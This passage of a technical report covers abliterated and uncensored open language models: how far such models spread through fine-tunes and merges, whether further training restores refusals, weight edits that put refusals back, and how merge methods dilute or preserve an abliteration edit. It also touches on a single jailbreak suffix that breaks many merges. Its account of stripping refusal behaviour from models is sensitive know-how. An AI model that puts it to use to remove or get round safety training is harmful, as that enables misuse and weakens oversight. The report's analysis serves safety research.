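Figures for open models in general suggest that building on someone else's derived model is fairly common. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models through their fine-tuning chains. Of the models used as bases, 42.8 percent were themselves fine-tunes. However, few chains were deep, and 90.1 percent of all the models went back to 161 roots. Repeated derivation is less important when measured by downloads, since Longpre and colleagues found that 7 percent of downloads went to models that had been through two or more rounds of it.

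Uncensored models could become parents more or less often than these averages. Somebody making a role-play or fiction model has a good reason to start from a parent that doesn't refuse. But a maker who cares about quality might avoid abliterated parents, some of which are noticeably worse at mathematics, and many people will use the official model because it is the obvious choice.

A few individual models have published family trees, though the figures are old:

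- In December 2024, the abliterated Llama 3.1 8B from huihui-ai had two fine-tunes, three merges and eight quantized copies on record.
- In the same month, FailSpy's abliterated Llama 3 had eight quantized copies, one of them from legraphista, in *Meta Llama 3 8B Instruct abliterated v3 IMat GGUF*.
- In August 2025, about two months after its release, Dolphin's Venice edition had two fine-tunes. One was Kraken, which already had a quantized copy of its own.

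Five of the 13 recorded children of huihui-ai's model were new models, a much larger share than in 10a Labs' totals. This fits the suspicion that keyword searches undercount children, but it comes from only one model, a popular one. Most uncensored models probably have no recorded children.

10a Labs found that 22 accounts made 31 percent of the originals, nearly 1,100 models. Hugging Face shows the current number of fine-tunes, merges and quantized copies on each model's page, so one person with a short script could collect better numbers in an afternoon.

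## Do refusals return when an uncensored model is fine-tuned again?

Fine-tuning an abliterated model can bring refusals back, even when nobody intends it to. In the most direct experiment on this, abliterated models went back to refusing most harmful requests after one kind of ordinary training but kept answering them after another. A few hundred refusals in the training data probably explain much of the recovery, though the experiment didn't isolate their effect.

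### Five abliterated models, trained again

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) abliterated five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They removed one direction completely from every layer of the three Llama models. In Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B, they used partial ablation and set the strength at each layer with a procedure based on Heretic.

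They then trained two copies of each abliterated model, updating all the weights instead of adding an adapter. One copy learned to reproduce example replies (supervised fine-tuning), using 262,144 questions and answers from OpenOrca, a public dataset of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answers. The other copy got reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model trained on human preferences scores the model's replies. The prompts came from a public Anthropic dataset.

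At each stage, the models received the same 100 harmful requests. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-pro, classified each reply as a refusal or compliance, counting a warning followed by an answer as compliance. Its verdicts matched those of a simple search for refusal phrases on 92.4 percent of 3,000 replies. Glass and colleagues read about a fifth of the disagreements and found that DeepSeek-V4-pro was right in every one they read.

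As a control, the last column of the table gives the refusal rate of the original, non-abliterated model after the same supervised training.

| Model | Original | Abliterated | Abliterated, then supervised training | Abliterated, then RLHF | Original, then supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 96% |
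| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 98% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | 79% |
| Mean | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% | 94% |

With 100 requests, chance could move any one of these figures by up to about 10 points, far too little to explain a rise from 6 to 61 percent. Results also vary between training runs, but Glass and colleagues repeated only one condition, Qwen3-14B with RLHF, where five runs gave refusal rates between 13 and 16 percent. They didn't repeat the supervised training, where the changes were much larger.

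### Measuring what is left of the abliteration

Glass and colleagues summarize each result with a preservation score:

P = (R(original) − R(retrained)) / (R(original) − R(abliterated))

R is the refusal rate. A score of 1 means that the abliteration kept its whole effect, and a score of 0 means that the refusal rate went back to where it started. For Llama-3.2-3B after supervised training,

P = (0.97 − 0.63) / (0.97 − 0.08) = 0.34 / 0.89 = 0.38

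Abliteration lowered this model's refusal rate by 89 points, and after the new training the rate was still 34 points below its original level. The average score across the five models was 0.31 after supervised training and 0.98 after RLHF.

After supervised training, the abliterated SOLAR had a refusal rate of 62 percent, compared with 79 percent for an unabliterated copy given the same training, so the abliteration still had some effect. This comparison is fairer than SOLAR's score of −0.04, which suggests a complete reversal. The score compares the retrained model with the original before any new training, when the original's refusal rate was 60 percent.

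Supervised training restored most of the other models' refusals, but each abliterated model still refused less often than its unabliterated counterpart given the same training. The gap ranged from 12 points for Qwen3-14B to 51 points for Llama-3-8B.

The two partially ablated models scored 0.15 and −0.04, lower than the three fully ablated models, all Llamas, which scored between 0.38 and 0.56. Perhaps a refusal signal is easier to strengthen again if ablation only weakened it. That would matter because many people now use Heretic. But neither partially ablated model was a Llama, so the difference could just as well come from the model family.

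### The refusals came back, but the edit stayed

Glass and colleagues compared the weights before and after the new training and found that almost all of the edit remained, so the training doesn't seem to have restored refusals by reversing the edit.

Let E be the part of the weights that the abliteration removed, and U the change that the later training made. The fraction of the edit that the training reversed is

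reversal = ⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of U and E and adding the results, and ‖E‖² is the same calculation with E and itself. If training put back exactly what the abliteration had removed, U would equal E and the reversal would be 1. The highest value in any run was 0.0079, or 0.79 percent, and the average was 0.09 percent. These figures cover 20 runs, half of which tested a different edit that made answers shorter. The 0.79 percent came from SOLAR after supervised training, the model whose refusal rate had recovered completely.

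In the abliterated models that got supervised training, what the models wrote along the refusal direction changed about 2.5 times as much as what they wrote along a random one. This change had little relation to what the abliteration had removed.

The earlier two-column example shows how this can happen. With d = (0.6, 0.8), the columns (2, 1) and (0, 3) contained 2 and 2.4 units of d, and abliteration reduced both amounts to zero. Suppose later training changes them to 0.024 and −0.02. The matrix then writes along d again, but the reversal is zero because 2 × 0.024 + 2.4 × (−0.02) = 0. It writes along d much more weakly than before, and in response to different inputs.

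Glass and colleagues measured the return of refusals and the survival of the edit. Their explanation, that the models had developed other pathways for refusing, is a conjecture. They didn't trace any such pathway or determine whether it was new or already present in the original model. They also didn't abliterate the retrained models again along the same direction. If the models still refused after that, it would be good evidence that their refusals no longer depended on that direction.

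Training can give a model more than one way to refuse. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that gave three models four to six directions each, any of which could cause refusals on its own. Adding any one of them made the model refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests. However, that method is designed to produce backup directions, and fine-tuning on OpenOrca is not.

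A simpler possibility is that the new writing along the refusal direction may matter more than its size suggests. It was only about 2 percent as large as the original, but a small change in weights can have a bigger effect on activations if it responds strongly to harmful prompts in particular. Glass and colleagues also measured only the attention and MLP matrices that write to the residual stream, so they could have missed changes elsewhere, such as in the matrices that determine which earlier tokens a layer uses.

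Research on models that lost their refusals without being abliterated suggests that small changes near the output can matter a lot. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training and then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples, after which it answered most harmful requests. Words typical of refusals still gained strength from layer to layer, but words typical of compliance now gained more. Replacing the activations after the last layer with those from before the fine-tuning restored 96.9 percent of the original preference for refusing. This result fits the idea that a model can stop refusing while retaining most of what it learned about when to refuse.

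Finding the abliteration edit in a model's weights after further fine-tuning may be good evidence of the model's ancestry, but it doesn't show that the model still answers harmful requests.

### What a few hundred refusals can do

Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 percent of OpenOrca's answers are explicit refusals. In a sample of 262,144, that is roughly 260.

OpenOrca's share seems very small. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, summarizes earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which a share 50 times as large, about 5 percent, was often enough to get safe replies to about 95 percent of harmful prompts. But the abliterated models had learned to refuse before they were abliterated, and restoring that behavior may take far fewer examples than teaching it for the first time.

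The results from Guo and colleagues support this. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had broken their models' refusals, 10 safety examples reduced the compliance rate to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. For one model, starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced compliance from 59.6 to 2.1 percent without any retraining. Scores on knowledge tests mostly held up after the retraining, although such tests don't measure whether a model has also begun refusing harmless requests.

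So 260 refusals could plausibly account for the recovery that Glass and colleagues found. But they didn't vary the number of refusals or train an abliterated model on OpenOrca with the refusals removed, so some of the recovery could have come from other features of the data, such as GPT-4's generally careful tone.

Their second edit provides some indirect evidence that an edit wears off when the training data contradicts it. They altered the same five models to give shorter answers, then put them through the same training. OpenOrca contains little that directly opposes short answers, and the average preservation score after supervised training was 0.73, compared with 0.31 for abliteration.

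The two models that recovered the most refusals also lost the most brevity. SOLAR lost its brevity completely, and Qwen3-14B kept a score of only 0.29. Qwen's low score is partly an artefact, because its answers were already short and a difference of about 10 tokens changed the score a lot. SOLAR's result is harder to dismiss, so some models may drift back toward their old behaviour more easily than others, whatever is in the data.

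The difference between supervised training and RLHF is also hard to interpret because the two used different datasets and the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, was ten times higher in the supervised training. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the methods themselves. Still, RLHF could plausibly restore fewer refusals because it can only strengthen replies that the model produces, and a model that refuses 6 harmful requests in 100 produces few refusals to strengthen.

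### OpenOrca and Dolphin's data

People who build on uncensored models often don't want refusals to return, and many use datasets with the refusals already removed. The best-known example is Dolphin's original dataset, which is closely related to OpenOrca.

OpenOrca and Dolphin both tried to reproduce the training data behind Orca, a Microsoft model. They took questions from a public collection called FLAN and had OpenAI's models answer them. OpenOrca's page lists about 1 million answers from GPT-4 and 3.2 million from GPT-3.5. *Dolphin*, Hartford's blog post announcing the series, lists about 1 million and 3.5 million. The main difference is that Hartford's team then filtered out "alignment, refusal, avoidance, and bias."

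The post doesn't give the number of answers removed. If refusals were as common in Dolphin's data as in OpenOrca, the 4.5 million answers would have included about 4,500 refusals. Deleting one row in a thousand could therefore determine whether an abliterated model starts refusing again. Hartford's filter also removed answers that weren't refusals, so it probably deleted more than 4,500.

Someone could test Glass and colleagues' explanation by training one copy of Heron-Abliterated, the invented model, on OpenOrca and another on the same data with the refusals deleted. If the explanation is right, the first copy would refuse much more than the second. A third copy, trained on data with extra refusals, would help to show how many examples it takes to bring refusals back. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

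Fine-tuning on data without refusals may also make a model refuse less. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning the official Llama 3.1 8B on 100 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, raised its compliance rate from 6 to 75 percent. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate rose from 7 to 64 percent. The original models that Glass and colleagues trained on OpenOrca kept refusing, perhaps because that dataset included 260 refusals. The training settings may also explain the difference, since Guo and colleagues used a learning rate five times higher and went through their examples five times instead of once.

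The effect on refusals also depends on the training data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares fine-tunes of seven chat models, each trained with adapters in three runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. Fine-tuning on Alpaca lowered the refusal rate in all 21 runs, typically by 22 points. Fine-tuning on data for narrow tasks usually changed it by a few points, although school mathematics problems lowered it by 23 to 35 points in one model. Repeated runs with the same model and data differed by as much as 26 points, so a maker who copies someone else's recipe exactly can't be sure of getting the same refusal rate.

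Most of this research started from models that still refused. An abliterated model has few refusals to lose, so further training on data without refusals would probably leave it about as compliant as before. If the fantasy dialogues used to train a role-play model like Tavernkeeper contain no refusals, the best guess is that the same holds for whatever its uncensored ancestor contributed.

The maker could still bring refusals back by accident. Suppose the fantasy dialogues make the model worse at ordinary questions, and the maker adds some OpenOrca data to fix this. Unless the maker searches the data for refusals first, a few hundred could easily get in. The finished model might then refuse half of a set of harmful requests, even though its parent's name contains the word "abliterated."

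Community makers also often train adapters. Glass and colleagues didn't test these, but they expect the edit to survive because an adapter has less freedom to change the weights. Refusals might still return even if the edit survives. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, adapters changed refusals much less than full fine-tuning did after 100 examples. The compliance rate was 2 percent with adapters and 75 percent with full fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, the rates were closer, at 45 and 71 percent. If adapters also restore refusals more slowly, a small adapter on an abliterated model would be less likely to bring them back than the results for full fine-tuning suggest.

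No one seems to have given an uncensored fine-tune such as Dolphin ordinary further training and measured its refusals before and after. The results for abliterated models may not carry over, especially to a Dolphin model made from a pretrained base, which has less safety training to recover.

### Restoring refusals on purpose

When announcing Dolphin, Hartford suggested that people add their own values with a "personalized alignment LoRA" (LoRA is the most common type of adapter). Researchers have since restored refusals to Dolphin models by editing the weights, without any training.

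Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, ran abliteration roughly in reverse. Instead of removing what each matrix writes along the refusal direction d, they added to it:

W′ = W + α·d·w̄ᵀ

Here α sets the strength, and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. For a typical input, the edited matrix adds a small push toward refusing.

It is difficult to find d in a model that hardly ever refuses. Abu Shairah and colleagues gave each Dolphin 3.0 model a system prompt telling it to decline harmful requests. They computed d while the model was following that instruction, edited the weights and then removed the prompt. The table gives the share of 550 harmful requests that the models refused. The last column shows the results when the researchers computed d without the prompt.

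| Dolphin 3.0 model | Before the edit | After the edit | After an edit computed without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5% | 46.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.0% | 86.0% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 100.0% | 88.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 47.8% |

The starting rates look surprisingly high for uncensored models. The Llama Guard 3 model classified replies as safe or unsafe, so a vague or useless answer could probably count as a refusal. The increases are still large. After the edit, the models answered at least 99.4 percent of harmless requests, and their scores on standard ability tests hardly changed.

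The 8-billion-weight model's compliance rate on HarmBench fell only from 54.7 to 47.2 percent, so Abu Shairah and colleagues go too far in describing it as fully realigned. The Qwen model's rate fell much further, from 52.8 to 20.9 percent, although it had looked less impressive in the first test. A perfect score on one set of requests therefore doesn't show that a model's refusals have returned in general.

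In the last column, only the 8-billion-weight model improved without the system prompt. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the uncensoring hadn't completely erased its refusal signal. But this Dolphin model started from a pretrained base, so the signal more likely came from pretraining or from refusals left in Dolphin's own data.

The same kind of edit raised the refusal rate much less in a model that had lost some of its refusals through fine-tuning. Training an adapter on an ordinary instruction dataset reduced the refusal rate of Llama 2 7B's chat model from 99.8 to 82.7 percent. Applying the edit after this training raised the rate only to 85.5 percent, while applying the edit beforehand kept the rate at 98.6 percent. Refusals may be easier to protect before fine-tuning than to restore afterward.

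Training an abliterated model to be safe again can also produce something other than refusals. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) starts from a copy of Llama 3 8B that the researchers abliterated with Heretic. They trained it using probes, small classifiers that detect harmful replies from the model's activations. The model learned to produce replies whose activations the probes classified as harmless, and the researchers kept updating the probes to stop it from learning to evade detection.

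The retrained model gave far fewer harmful answers, but it explicitly refused at most 1 percent of harmful requests, so it would still look fully uncensored if judged only by its refusal rate. It often answered a different question. When the researchers asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, it said that a "bomb" can be an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other replies were garbled or only appeared to comply.

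This training was also difficult to undo by abliteration. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, a second round with Heretic changed the retrained models' scores by between −0.03 and +0.07. The same procedure raised the official Llama 3 8B's score from 0.09 to 0.76. The difference makes sense because the retrained models had few refusals to remove.

Models trained on harmful answers seem harder to repair than models that have merely drifted from safe behaviour. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained four official models to answer unsafe questions, then used six training methods to try to restore safe behaviour in two of them, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Most repairs were partial, and some attempts made a model less safe than before. The strongest method overall, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, also noticeably lowered Llama 3.1's scores on ability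 tests. When the researchers alternated between breaking and repairing Llama 3.1 for five rounds, both processes became less effective, and the model's general ability declined modestly.

For descendants of an abliterated model, the survival of the edit suggests a cheaper repair. Subtracting the abliterated copy's weights from the official model's gives E. Since fine-tuning leaves the edit almost untouched, adding E to the descendant's weights should put back most of what is missing while keeping the later training:

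θ(repaired) = θ(descendant) + E

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a related repair, writing the original model's refusal direction back into the weights of a model that has lost refusals through fine-tuning. None of these studies tested the subtraction on a descendant of an abliterated model. If later training had already restored some refusals in another way, adding E might make the model refuse too much. The repair also requires the user to know that the model has an abliterated ancestor, and which one.

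## What happens to refusals when an uncensored model is merged with others?

Merging an uncensored model with a model that refuses usually produces a model with a refusal rate between theirs, but the result depends on the merge weights, the method and the model family. In the most detailed test so far, official models answered harmful requests only slightly more often when an abliterated copy made up a fifth of the mixture, and more often with each additional fifth. Some merging methods don't dilute the abliteration at all, no matter how many other models are included.

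### How the common methods combine weights

Merging works because models fine-tuned from the same parent stay close to it. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that the weights of such models tend to lie in one connected region where models perform well, so a weighted average of two of them usually works too. The average can be worse than the two models by at most an amount proportional to the squared distance between them. An abliterated copy is very close to its original, so merging the two should rarely break anything.

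Linear averaging takes a weighted average of every number, with weights that add up to 1:

θ(merge) = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) treats each parent's weights as an arrow and follows the arc between the two arrows, so the result doesn't come out shorter than its parents. If Ω is the angle between them,

θ(merge) = [sin(αΩ)/sin Ω]θ₁ + [sin((1 − α)Ω)/sin Ω]θ₂

When two models' weight vectors are nearly parallel, the arc between them is almost a straight line, so SLERP gives the same result as averaging. This happened in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026), which merged two fine-tunes of a small Google model. Mergekit, a popular merging tool, treats weights as parallel when their cosine similarity is above 0.9995, and the similarity between these two fine-tunes was above 0.99987 in every layer.

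Task arithmetic adds task vectors to a common starting model. The strengths λ don't have to add up to 1:

θ(merge) = θ(start) + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

TIES also adds task vectors, but first tries to remove noise and conflicts. *TIES-Merging* (2023) introduced the method, and *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. In each task vector, set the smallest entries to zero.
2. At each position, add up what is left across the task vectors and note whether the sum is positive or negative.
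3. Average the entries that have that sign and ignore the others.
4. Multiply the result by λ and add it to the starting model.

If τ* stands for the outcome of the third step, then

θ(merge) = θ(start) + λτ*

For example, if three models have the entries 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 at some position, their sum is positive, so TIES drops the −0.2 and averages the other two to get 0.3.

DARE deletes entries at random. It drops each entry of a task vector with probability p and enlarges the rest to compensate:

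τ(DARE) = (m ⊙ τ)/(1 − p)

Here m is a random pattern of zeros and ones, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. DARE-TIES then applies the sign steps of TIES.

### Averaging dilutes the abliteration

A fully abliterated matrix W′ writes nothing along the refusal direction d. If V is the matching matrix in the other parent, the merge writes

dᵀ(αW′ + (1 − α)V) = (1 − α)dᵀV

The merge therefore keeps a fraction 1 − α of the other parent's output along d. If the other parent is the unedited original (V = W), the merged matrix is W − α·ddᵀW, which is a partial ablation with a = α.

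Take d = (0.6, 0.8) again, and suppose the original matrix outputs h = (2, 1), which contains 2.0 units of d. With α = 0.3, the merge outputs

(2, 1) − 0.3 × 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.64, 0.52)

This contains 0.6 × 1.64 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 1.4 units of d, or 70 percent of the original amount. An equal average of five models, one of them abliterated, would keep 80 percent of the average amount the other four write along d.

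SLERP would rarely change this. If a matrix with 4,096 rows writes about as strongly along d as along any other direction, d accounts for 1/4,096 of its squared magnitude, and the cosine similarity between W and W′ is √(1 − 1/4,096), or about 0.9999. Mergekit would use plain averaging unless d's share were more than four times as large.

Having two abliterated parents doesn't guarantee that the merge is fully abliterated. Editors who use different prompts get somewhat different directions. If one parent lacks d₁ and the other lacks d₂, their equal average is

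W − ½(d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ)W

Almost nothing is left along either direction when the two are nearly the same. If they are perpendicular, half is left along each, so the merge could in principle refuse requests that both parents answer. This could happen in ultimate-llama-merged, a merge of three abliterated Llama models, although directions computed from similar prompts on similar models should be close.

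Merges that stack layers from different models also leave the edit undiluted. Layers from the abliterated parent still write nothing along d, while layers from the other parent write as much as before. The effect depends on which layers came from which model. Petrov's test suggests that a few layers could matter a great deal, since partially editing a single layer stopped every refusal.

### Task arithmetic can apply all of it

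When the starting model is the official one, the task vector of its abliterated copy is just the edit with a minus sign:

τ(abliterated) = −ddᵀW

Adding the abliterated model's task vector at strength 1 cancels everything the starting model writes along d. If a second task vector τ₂ is also added at strength λ₂, the merged model writes only λ₂dᵀτ₂ along d, which comes from the second model's training. Unlike in an average, adding more parents doesn't weaken the cancellation. At a strength above 1, what the starting model writes along d reverses sign.

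The choice of starting model matters too. Suppose that, for some input, one matrix in the invented model Heron writes 2.0 units along d. The same matrix writes 1.5 in Heron's pretrained base, 2.1 in the fiction-writing fine-tune Heron-Stories, and nothing in Heron-Abliterated. Three ways of merging the last two models give three different amounts:

| Merge of Heron-Abliterated and Heron-Stories | Units written along d |
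|---|---|
| Average, half of each | 1.05 |
| Task arithmetic from Heron, both strengths 1 | 0.1 |
| Task arithmetic from the pretrained base, both strengths 1 | 0.6 |

In the second row, the abliteration adds −2.0 and the fiction training adds 0.1 to Heron's 2.0. In the third row, both task vectors also contain Heron's own instruction and safety training. The sum is 1.5 − 1.5 + 0.6, and part of the safety training comes back through Heron-Stories. Makers often use lower strengths than this. With both task vectors at half strength, starting from the pretrained base gives 1.05, the same as the average.

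Driftwood's card could name both of its parents correctly and still omit how its maker combined them, which matters most for its refusals.

### Would TIES trim the edit away?

TIES discards the smallest entries in each task vector, but it ranks them only against other entries in the same vector. Even an edit made up of many small changes, such as abliteration, therefore keeps its largest entries.

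The earlier two-column matrix shows the effect. Its columns were (2, 1) and (0, 3), and abliteration subtracted (1.2, 1.6) and (1.44, 1.92). If TIES keeps the larger half of these four subtracted numbers, 1.6 and 1.92, and λ = 1, the merged columns are (2, −0.6) and (0, 1.08). They contain 0.72 and 0.864 units of d, compared with 2 and 2.4 in the original and none after a full abliteration. Keeping half the entries therefore still removes 64 percent of d from each column.

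In a real matrix, the largest entries should account for even more of the edit. Each entry of the edit is one number from d multiplied by one number from the row dᵀW, so the entries are very uneven in size. If both sets of numbers follow a bell curve, the largest fifth of the entries make up about 85 percent of the edit, measured by squared magnitude. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* that deleting individual entries often breaks up the row-and-column structure of a change. The trimmed edit would no longer be exactly rank one, but it would still remove most of what the matrix writes along d.

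Trimming could remove more of the edit if the starting model is the pretrained base. The task vector then also contains all the changes from instruction training, which are probably several times larger than the edit. Those changes would mainly determine which entries TIES keeps, so keeping a fifth of the entries might keep only about a fifth of the edit. Trimming would also discard much of the other parents' safety training, which makes the overall effect on refusals hard to predict.

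TIES also leaves out the abliterated parent's entry when another parent's change to the same weight is larger and has the opposite sign. DARE drops entries at random, regardless of size, and enlarges the ones it keeps, so the edit has its original strength on average, with random noise added.

All of this is reasoning about single matrices, and a model's refusal rate need not change in proportion to what they write along d.

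### Refusals at five merge weights

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues warned early on, in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), that misaligned behaviour could pass from one parent to a merged model. They found this by using the classifier Llama Guard to label merged models' replies to a fixed set of harmful requests. Later measurements show that the effect of one misaligned parent varies widely.

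The most useful evidence comes from *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which merged three official models with publicly available abliterated copies, using four methods and five merge weights, and sent each merge the 400 HarmBench requests. A reply counted as compliance only if two separate judges labeled it unsafe. This rule matched the researchers' own labels on 84 of the 100 replies they labeled by hand.

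The table shows compliance rates averaged over the four methods. A weight of 0 gives the official model, and a weight of 1 applies the abliteration in full.

| Official model | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.5% | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.2% | 58.4% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 19.4% | 24.5% | 30.3% | 38.6% | 53.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.3% | 51.3% | 56.9% | 59.7% | 62.4% | 64.5% |

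In all three models, these rates change gradually as the partial ablation gets stronger. This fits the idea that each request has its own threshold for triggering a refusal, so weakening the signal would push requests below their thresholds a few at a time.

Compliance rose differently in each model family as the abliterated copy's weight in the merge increased. Qwen's rose by 41 points, 26 of them between weights of 0.4 and 0.8. Llama's rose later, with 15 of its 37 points coming in the last step, from 0.8 to 1. Mistral refused few requests to begin with, so its compliance had less room to rise. The rates on either side of 0.5 suggest that a half-and-half merge would answer about 40 percent of the requests for Qwen, 27 percent for Llama and 58 percent for Mistral.

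The absolute numbers look low for abliterated models. The two-judge rule is strict and HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text complicate the scoring, so the changes along each row are more informative than the absolute numbers.

Ma and colleagues also report that the four methods agreed to within 3.5 points, and conclude that the effect comes from the abliterated model and not from the merging method. That is true of this experiment, but the setup made it almost inevitable. With one task vector and one starting model, linear averaging and task arithmetic are the same calculation, so the gaps of up to 2.6 points between them are noise. TIES also has no sign conflicts to resolve, so its sign step does nothing, as *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) notes, having used TIES in the same situation for a different purpose. The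 methods should differ more when two or more parents have their own task vectors, as in most community merges.

For three other official models, Ma and colleagues tested only one weight, 0.6. Compliance rose from 8 to 28 percent in Qwen2.5 14B, from 12 to 42 percent in Phi-4-mini and from 2 to 14 percent in Gemma 2 9B. Compliance stayed low in the Gemma merge even though most of the mixture was an abliterated model. That model was made with a different procedure, though, and may have been less compliant itself.

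### Different uncensored parents

Ma and colleagues merged several other uncensored versions of Qwen2.5 7B into the official model, again at a weight of 0.6. One, which they call Orion, is a fine-tune.

| Uncensored parent | Compliance of the parent | Compliance of the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Abliterated copy from the main experiment | 61% | 46% |
| Orion, an uncensored fine-tune | 63% | 47% |
| Josiefied v2, abliterated by someone else | 68% | 62% |

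A third abliterated model, Josiefied v1, answered only 21 percent of the requests, about as many as official Qwen. Merging it in did no measurable harm.

The results for the other three are less consistent. Ma and colleagues say that the damage depends on how compliant the uncensored parent is, but Josiefied v2 was only 5 points more compliant than Orion, while its merge was 15 points more compliant than Orion's. Perhaps Josiefied v2's edit is stronger than it needs to be, so 60 percent of it is still enough to stop most refusals. The parent's compliance rate wouldn't show this, because a stronger edit can't raise the rate on requests the model already answers.

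Orion's task vector was only about an eighth as large as the abliteration edit and had almost nothing in common with it, yet it affected the merge about as much. A small, targeted change from fine-tuning can evidently still have an effect after a merge dilutes it. This is relevant to Dolphin-style parents, but Orion started from the official assistant. A Dolphin model made from a pretrained base differs from that assistant in everything the two learned after pretraining, and nobody seems to have tested merges of the two at several weights.

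### When refusing wins

Choudhary and colleagues merged two models that had both been trained from Gemma 3 1B. They trained one to refuse harmful requests using WildJailbreak, a collection of trick prompts, and it refused 88.0 percent of harmful requests. They trained the other to grade how harmful medical prompts are on a scale from 0 to 3. It refused only 0.8 percent of harmful requests, because it replied with a grade instead. The second model isn't uncensored in the usual sense, but the merge does show what happens when a model that rarely refuses harmful requests is combined with one that refuses most of them.

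In the first experiment, the refusing model had about 29 times as much training data as the grading model. A second experiment repeated the merges with a refusing model trained on the same amount of data as the grading model. Every merge used half of each parent.

| Model | Refusal rate, unequal data | Refusal rate, equal data |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing parent | 88.0% | 77.0% |
| Grading parent | 0.8% | 0.8% |
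| Linear merge | 81.1% | 58.8% |
| SLERP merge | 81.2% | 58.8% |
| TIES merge | 82.2% | 69.2% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 85.3% | 29.2% |

The merges kept nearly all the refusals. If refusal rates averaged the way weights do, the first column would show about 44 percent for the merges. They also lost almost all the grading ability, with accuracy falling from 77.0 percent to at most 12.9 percent.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the size of the task vectors. In the first experiment, the refusing model's task vector was four to five times as large as the other model's in each layer. The two vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions, so they didn't cancel each other out. Where their signs conflicted, the refusing model's change was larger 73.5 percent of the time. The equal-data results also fit this explanation, since every merge refused less when the refusing model's task vector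 was smaller. But the refusing parent trained on less data was also worse at refusing, so the experiment can't fully separate the two causes.

DARE-TIES went from the highest refusal rate to the lowest, 29.2 percent, almost the same as the original Gemma model's 28.7 percent. Choudhary and colleagues think random deletion removed too many of the refusing model's changes once those changes were small. That could be right, but a single random draw on a model with one billion weights is weak evidence.

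Refusals came back for harmless requests as well. The original Gemma declined about 7 percent of harmless prompts, and the first set of merges declined between 19 and 27 percent. Merging an uncensored model with a heavily safety-trained one could produce a model that refuses too much.

Whether large task vectors from other parents can override an abliteration depends on the merge method. In task arithmetic from the official model, a full-strength abliteration cancels what the original weights write along d, however large the other task vectors are. In TIES, larger task vectors from the other parents can outvote it. Ma and colleagues found that the task vector of an ordinary medical adapter was 78 percent as large as the abliteration edit, so an adapter-trained parent would win some of those votes and a thoroughly trained one might win most of them.

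### Merges can lose refusals without an uncensored parent

Ma and colleagues ran the same experiment with an ordinary mathematics adapter in place of the abliterated copy. In Mistral 7B, the adapter raised compliance from 48 to about 65 percent, as much as the abliterated copy did. In Qwen and Llama, the adapter appeared to make the models safer, but Ma and colleagues traced most of that effect to how copyright requests were scored.

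Merges can also be vulnerable when every parent has kept its safety training. Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* that adding one string of text to the end of harmful requests often got answers from many different merges descended from the same pretrained model. They attribute this weakness to that shared model, not to any one parent.

Merging a model with its pretrained base can also weaken refusals. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged the assistant versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B with their pretrained bases at weights from 0.1 to 0.9. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, got worse as the base's share grew and settled near the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60 and 62 percent for Qwen.

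The paper argues that such merges add no new risk, because the pretrained base is already public and any mixture is at least as safe as the base alone. The first reason is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow from the arithmetic, since a merge can behave unlike either parent. A pretrained base also follows instructions poorly, so a merge that follows them well but has lost half its refusals could be more useful to someone with bad intentions than either parent.

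So a merged model may answer harmful requests without having an uncensored ancestor. The Gemma 2 result suggests that a merge may also refuse most such requests even if an uncensored parent supplied more than half its weights.

### Merging without losing refusals

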